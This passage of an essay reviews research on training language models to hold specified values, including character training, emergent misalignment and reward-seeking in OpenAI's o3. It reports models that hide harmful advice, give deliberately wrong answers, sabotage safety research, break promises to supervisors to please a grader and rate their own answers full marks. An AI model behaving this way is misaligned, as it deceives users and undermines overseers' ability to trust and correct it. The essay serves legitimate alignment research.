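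Questionnaires about culture have similar problems. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave survey questions to five chat models, including GPT-4o. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Base models are generally worse than chat models at following a questionnaire's format. A single questionnaire therefore can't establish whether a base model is neutral. Ceron and colleagues' result is more reliable, at least about the direction of the lean, because they tested many wordings.

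### Looking for a goal inside the network

A laboratory could replace a model's goal without retraining it if the network kept that goal in one place. John Wentworth proposed doing this in 2022 in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He assumes that a capable AI will develop an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as what its user intends, and also a general search process that can find plans for any target. Engineers would find both inside the network and make the concept the search process's target. This would resemble Vanderelst and Winfield's change to one line of their robot's code, except that engineers would first have to find what to change.

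Wentworth admits that either assumption could fail, and that he wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, critics mainly attacked the idea of a general search process. They argued that searching is slow, so training favours shortcuts, and many shortcuts work for only one goal. For example, the chess program Stockfish relies on rules of thumb for winning and on tables of solved endgames. Making it collect as many pawns as possible instead would mean replacing both. Millidge's argument that switchable agents need a lot of computation rests on the same point.

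Wentworth replied that a system can have general methods for finding shortcuts. For example, ignoring a maze's walls gives the straight-line distance, which is a useful guide to any destination. He also pointed out that people take on many kinds of tasks at work. One colleague had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and ship books abroad by Christmas. This is good evidence that people can plan flexibly, but someone who finds housing because it is their job hasn't changed what they ultimately care about. One critic eventually accepted that a network could be built as Wentworth imagined, but still expected real ones to be more specialised.

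*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a real but small network, trained by reinforcement learning and not on text. The network learned to reach a piece of cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Predictions based on three distances, including how far away the cheese was, were correct 82% of the time, compared with 71% for always guessing the cheese.

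About halfway through the network, information passes through 128 channels, each a grid of numbers corresponding roughly to the maze. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of these channels tracked the cheese. When they changed just one of the 32,768 numbers so that a channel indicated a different square, the network often went there instead. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the usual route to the top right corner.

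The experiment shows that part of a trained network's target can be separate enough to edit. But the edit changed only where the network represented the cheese, not its tendency to approach it. Editing those channels could not make the network avoid cheese or visit every square. Its habit of heading for the corner, which also influenced where it went, was elsewhere in the network.

Researchers have since found comparable structures in language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language model had to reach a goal on a grid. The researchers could use the model's internal activity to reconstruct a rough map showing where the model and the goal were. The map was more complex than a list of coordinates. As the model reasoned, its activity shifted from representing the layout to representing the next move, so an engineer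 who wanted to edit the goal would have to do so at the right moment.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to finding a goal in one place. It studies models as they write multi-step programs, such as sorting procedures. Certain attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, encode the next step before the model writes it. When the researchers transferred this encoding to a program in another programming language, the model carried out the same step in that language. The encoding therefore represents what to do separately from the code for doing it. The researchers could also translate the encoding into plain English. Outside programming, such translations gave information about the intentions of a misaligned model.

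These heads encode the next step of a task, which is much shorter-lived than the values a laboratory wants to load. Replacing that step would change the next few lines of a program, but the step after it would presumably still come from the prompt and what the model learned in training.

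## Training a language model to hold specified values

Engineers train a whole language model to behave as if it held the values they have chosen, because they can't yet change its values by editing one part of the network. The training often works, but better for some values than for others, and it can change other things about the model too.

### Characters from a written constitution

In AI development, a constitution is a written list of the principles or traits that developers want a model to have. Anthropic and OpenAI both use such documents to shape their assistants, but they don't publish their full methods. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) developed an open method and used it to give each of three small models 11 different characters. Most of the characters, such as the sarcastic, poetic and nonchalant ones, differed mainly in manner, but three had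 more to do with values. The "flourishing" character puts the good of humanity first, the "loving" one cares about all living beings, and the "misaligned" one hides harmful advice behind apparent helpfulness.

Each constitution consisted of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously". A larger model read the constitution and answered a set of prompts in character, while the small model answered the same prompts in its usual way. The researchers used direct preference optimization to make the small model favour the larger model's answers. The small model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its new character, including Wikipedia-style biographies of itself, and held 2,000 conversations with itself. Finally, the researchers trained the small model on these reflections and conversations.

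To measure how far the characters had changed, Maiya and colleagues told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing which. Another model judged which trait it had picked. They repeated this thousands of times with about 150 traits, then ranked the traits by how often each model chose them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. Three models with different defaults ended up with much the same character, which is good evidence that this sort of training can replace a default.

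The new characters were also fairly robust. When prompted to drop any role-play and answer as their true selves, the trained models stayed in character more reliably than models that had only received instructions. In another test, the original model gave the first answer in a conversation and the trained model continued it. A classifier that guessed the character from the continuation scored 0.95 for two of the models and 0.86 for the third, where 1 is perfect.

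But a classifier can recognise a sarcastic or poetic model from its wording alone. Maiya and colleagues say their training changes manner more than content. In their example, a question about where to buy steroids, all the characters they quote decline to help, each in its own tone. These tests are therefore better evidence of style than of whether the "flourishing" model would give anything up for humanity.

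The researchers also tested whether the three value-laden characters lost any ability. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and ARC Challenge, a set of science questions.

| Model and test | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 67.4 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science | 59.2 | 56.0 | 58.4 | 41.9 |
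| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 74.1 | 74.2 | 74.4 | 73.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, science | 59.0 | 61.3 | 60.5 | 52.7 |

The misaligned model gets more questions wrong than the model trained to be kind, which could mean either that it lost more ability or that it is following its constitution. That constitution includes instructions to mislead people, and many of the model's training examples contained subtly wrong answers. Separating the two explanations would require testing the misaligned model on tasks where a correct answer serves its aims.

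### When narrow training changes everything else

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code also changed its behaviour on subjects unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, summarises this and later work, in which models that had learned one narrow kind of misbehaviour also gave harmful advice, deceived people or sabotaged safety research.

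Some hope that a model's values form a separate module, which would govern its conduct everywhere and be unaffected by training on other things. Emergent misalignment is evidence that values do govern conduct broadly, but also that unrelated training can change them. A common explanation is that training on insecure code makes the model more likely to act as a harmful persona, which then affects its answers on every subject. If that is right, models do have something like a shared source of values, but an engineer who only meant to change how a model writes code can alter that source too.

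Jagadeesh and colleagues, at OpenAI, tried to produce the same effect in the other direction. They wrote descriptions of 15 good traits, including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility, and generated realistic conversations that tested these traits in 12 areas, such as health, law and engineering. In one, a manager wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots before a VIP visit in 50 minutes, and the change would require a firmware update. A good answer avoids the update if possible, or limits it to a few idle robots. They trained one model with these conversations as 5% of its reinforcement learning, and a second model with the same amount of computation but without the conversations.

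The first model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and good conduct, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three. In a stricter experiment, all the added conversations were about health, but the model still improved on 17 tests outside health, including some on deception and cheating in code.

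But the shared source of values can't fully explain a model's conduct. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared a range of OpenAI models on many alignment tests, the average correlation between scores on two tests was only about 0.11. A single underlying factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with 15 to 21% expected by chance. So a model's conduct seems to have a common component, but most of it varies from test to test.

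The model with the added conversations also resisted harmful prompts better, and lost less of its good behaviour when the researchers trained it to give unsafe medical answers. Prompts could still steer it towards good behaviour. On the test of replaceability this is a bias, because the model's values are harder to change in one direction than in the other, though people who agree with the chosen values will welcome it.

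Some of the traits may also be harder to instil than others. Recent models from several companies scored relatively badly on corrigibility and on being open about their own reasoning. The lower scores could instead reflect harder questions, since a test of corrigibility may not be as easy as a test of fairness.

### Which stage of training sets the values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied whether the opinions a model expresses come mainly from imitating example answers or from later training on comparisons. They collected 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and climate change, and asked four models these questions at many points during training. GPT-4o then classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

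The first stage had a large and rapid effect. The researchers used two popular collections of example answers. WildChat contains real conversations with a chatbot, and 72% of its relevant answers are neutral. Alpaca contains invented tasks, and 67% of its relevant answers are supportive. On immigration, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters became 38 percentage points more neutral when it trained on WildChat, and its neutrality was close to its peak after 9% of the training. When the same model trained on Alpaca, it became 15 points more supportive and barely more neutral.

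People made both collections mainly to teach models to follow instructions, but the models also learned opinions about immigration from them, because an example answer shows what sort of position to take as well as how to respond. This is further evidence against an isolated module, since engineers can't easily teach a model to answer without also teaching it some values.

Later training on two standard sets of comparisons usually changed these positions much less. In most pairs, the preferred answer and the rejected one took nearly the same stance and differed in tone, length or style. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which is too strong for some of their figures. On climate change, two of the three training methods made a model 20 and 27 points more supportive, more than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

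The researchers then wrote 9,453 pairs of answers that did disagree, one for and one against, and trained models to prefer one side. With PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, the Llama model's support on immigration changed by 2 points at most. The penalty for moving away from the starting model probably limited the change, since reducing that penalty allowed larger changes. Direct preference optimization increased support by 53 points when the researchers trained the model to prefer supportive answers. When they trained it to prefer opposing answers, it moved toward opposition but did not make it its main position.

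The two sets of training data differed only in that the labels "preferred" and "rejected" were swapped. The effort was therefore equal, and opposing something is no more complicated than supporting it, yet the model adopted one value much more strongly than the other. This fails the test that equally complex values should take equal effort to instill, because the model already leaned toward one of them.

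### The pull back towards the pretrained model

Bhatia and colleagues started from base models that had already learned from an enormous amount of text. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji and colleagues, 2024) argues that this text continues to influence a model after later training. The argument treats a language model as a text compressor, because a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. Further training worsens the model's compression of each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining text is 1,000 times larger than the data used to teach values, further training should worsen the compression of the values data about 1,000 times as much as that of the pretraining text.

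Ji and colleagues call this property elasticity. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on their work, describes two of its predicted effects. Pretrained models are hard to align (resistance), and more thoroughly aligned models return to their earlier behaviour faster when disturbed (rebound). In Ji and colleagues' experiments, reversing a model's alignment was consistently easier than producing it, as measured by training loss. Rebound was also stronger in larger models, which lost their new behaviour quickly at first and then more slowly.

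The theory depends on an assumption about how the content of a dataset is distributed, and Ji and colleagues lacked the resources to test it across all of pretraining and alignment. It must also be reconciled with other results, such as Baines and colleagues' finding that their trading model mostly abandoned the Charter after a change to 2% of its examples. A small amount of late training can therefore outweigh a large amount of earlier text.

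The content of the late training probably explains much of the difference. The changed examples showed directly which motive should take priority. The comparisons that Bhatia and colleagues took from standard collections mostly didn't indicate which stance was better, so the earlier stance persisted. Harmless tasks don't demonstrate values either, which may be why training on them partly undid the post-training of Tice and colleagues' models. A laboratory can thus expect clear examples to override a model's earlier values, but it can't assume that the new values will last through later training on something else.

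### Preferences that nobody specified

If a laboratory postpones choosing a model's values, the model may acquire some in the meantime. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether a single utility function could account for the choices that models make across many scenarios. It reports that more capable models have more coherent preferences, including some that their developers did not choose, and warns about "the risk of deferring questions about which values an AI should hold".

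This finding warrants caution. A model's choices between scenarios may depend on the wording and order of the options, as the survey answers that Khan and colleagues studied did. Its stated choices also may not match what it does, as with the trading model that endorsed the Charter but mostly chose profit. Even a utility function that fits all of a model's choices only summarizes them, and doesn't show that the network stores the function in one place where an engineer could replace it.

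A small experiment gives a more vivid example of values that nobody chose. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a 2-billion-parameter model set its own reward. The model answered 2,400 questions, mostly about itself, and scored each answer from 0 to 9 without any criteria. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring answers more likely. Zhong repeated this 60 times with the same starting model and the same questions in the same order.

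Each of the 60 runs produced a somewhat different character. One professed love for the universe, another was a Party loyalist, and another learned to say that its answer deserved full marks. Many claimed to have feelings, which the original model had always denied, although some of these were just saying yes to everything. Zhong describes the work as a toy project, and a larger model might behave differently. Still, the model developed a character without the developers' criteria, and small accidents early in training determined which one.

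### How training strengthens traits it doesn't reward

Zhong's runs are an extreme case of something that can happen in ordinary reinforcement learning. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe it with an equation that George Price devised for evolutionary biology. Let s be the amount of some trait in an answer, such as flattery, and let T be its average over all the model's answers. After a training step, each answer is ω times as likely as before. The average of ω is 1, because the probabilities still have to add up to 1. The change in the trait is therefore:

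T(after) − T(before) = E(ω × s) − E(s) = Cov(ω, s)

Here E means the average before the step, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with more of the trait become more likely. (The full equation has a second term for traits whose measurement changes during training, such as patterns inside the network.)

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and a training step makes each correct answer 1.2 times as likely and each wrong answer 0.8 times as likely. If 30% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones flatter the user, the step raises the share of all answers that are flattering from 20% to 22%. The reward depended only on correctness, but flattery also increased because it was more common among correct answers.

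Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from the user, and training rewarded only correct answers. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model learned to follow almost every hint, including wrong ones. With four options, a hint that is right half the time is more reliable than guessing. The equation closely predicted how fast the model's tendency to follow hints grew.

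It also implies that a trait completely absent from a model's answers can't grow through selection, however much reward it would bring. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a related rule for the speed of change. For each batch of training, the change in a behaviour is roughly:

change = learning constant × current share of answers × average advantage

A behaviour's advantage is how much better than average it scores under the reward. If one value appears in 20% of a model's answers and another in 0.2%, and both have the same advantage, training initially reinforces the first 100 times as strongly. The report applied a version of this reasoning to rewards for different principles in 318 training runs. With its constant fitted on a single run, the equation gave predictions that had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual improvements.

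Some values are easier to train into a language model than others. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a value that the starting model already shows occasionally, but a very rare one may need example answers first. Engineers also can't judge what a reward will teach from the reward alone. They need to know which other traits tend to accompany high-scoring answers in that particular model.

### Learning to please the grader

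Training might strengthen a model's interest in reward itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's answers, such as a program that runs tests on its code. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one can behave identically.

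To tell them apart, the researchers gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. One copy trained on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other trained on documents that reversed these preferences. Neither set of documents described an AI acting on them. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

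| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Both versions came from a single reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The pattern was similar but weaker for harmless choices, such as whether to write a loop or a more compact expression in Python. Over 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly favored the grader over users and leaders. When the documents described a conflict between users and leaders, with no grader involved, the preference changed comparatively little.

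The researchers sensibly checked the method by training three other models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. In a set of short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. But the o3 results come from coding tasks, and they don't show how a released model with safety training would behave.

A reward-seeking model's goal is the grader's approval, and its developers' values are only a means to it. It resembles a goal-agnostic agent in that it looks very easy to give new goals, because engineers can change what it does by changing its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that nothing makes such a model follow its developers' intentions when it thinks no grader is present. Correcting it is also difficult, because training it on a case where it misbehaved may only teach it what the grader wants in that case.

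### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. The framework is meant to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits, so that developers can deal with the cause.

The variety of the training may be one such pressure. The essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore the hypothesis that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. It divides an AI's attempts at a task into those that reason about the reward and those that don't:

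average reward = p × (skill when seeking reward) + (1 − p) × (local skill)

The share of attempts that seek reward, p, rises if reward-seeking scores better than local skill, meaning the habits that work in one environment. It stops rising if local skill catches up.

Suppose a laboratory can run 10,000 training updates. With 10 environments, the model gets 1,000 updates in each, which may be enough to learn good local habits. With 1,000 environments, it gets only 10 in each, so local habits stay poor. Reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader rewards, could still improve with all 10,000 updates because it applies in every environment. In the essay's simulations, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed before it prevails over local habits, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales.

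This argument assumes that the model at least sometimes seeks reward before training, that reasoning about the grader at first earns higher scores than local habits do, and that this reasoning carries over between environments better than those habits. The last assumption is open to doubt because arithmetic and careful reading also help in many environments, so varied training could strengthen them instead. Working out what a grader rewards may also help little if the model lacks the local skill to provide it.

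The evidence is mixed so far. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (LessWrong, 2026), vigji tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify.) This suggests that reinforcement learning needn't produce reward-seekers, but it doesn't refute the result for o3, which was trained differently.

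Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is only one of several motivations that training could favour equally, and that it is far from certain any of them will arise. Developers may be able to make better motivations more likely, for example through inoculation prompting, which changes the instructions during training so that the behaviour the grader rewards is closer to what the model has been asked to do. A model that follows instructions is then at less of a disadvantage to one that seeks reward. Højmark and colleagues consider this a partial remedy that can still have undesirable effects outside training.

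### A fair comparison between value systems

These experiments tested neutrality only indirectly. Maiya and colleagues came closest, because they used one method to give the same models many characters. But their main robustness results are averages over all 11 characters, and they measured general abilities for only three. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on many value systems, with equal effort, and compare the results for each.

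The choice of value systems would matter a great deal. Twenty might include several moral theories, religious and political outlooks, a company's devotion to profit, and some arbitrary aims that no one holds. It would help to include opposites, such as protecting secrets and exposing them. Opposites are about equally complicated to state, so a large difference in cost between them would more likely come from the model than from the goals. The researchers would then measure at least four things:

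| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Cost | The number of examples before the model acts on the values in 90% of new situations, and any loss of ability on unrelated tasks |
| Fidelity | What the model does when its values conflict with a user's wishes or an easy reward, and nobody mentions the values |
| Stability | How much of this conduct survives training on harmless tasks, or on data with a few opposing examples |
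| Replaceability | The number of examples it takes to change from one value system to another, compared with installing the second from the start |

With 20 value systems, there are 380 possible changes from one to another. Testing these changes could reveal values that are easy to install but hard to remove. A test that installs values only once would not show this.

The researchers would also have to distinguish bias from a lack of information. Before training, they could have the model predict what a committed follower of each value system would do in the test situations. If it predicted a utilitarian's choices correctly 95% of the time and those of a small religious community only 60%, some of the difference in fidelity after training would come from a lack of information about the community. That would still count against this model's neutrality, but engineers could correct it by adding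 text about the community to the training data. Any difference that remained after that would be harder to remove.

Each value system would need several runs, since Zhong's 60 runs diverged from identical starting points. Tests of ability should use tasks where correct answers serve the values in question, because otherwise a saboteur that gives wrong answers on purpose will look incompetent. The comparison should also cover models of several sizes. Ji and colleagues found that larger models return to their earlier behaviour more strongly, so values that seem stable in a model with 8 billion parameters might not last in a much bigger one.
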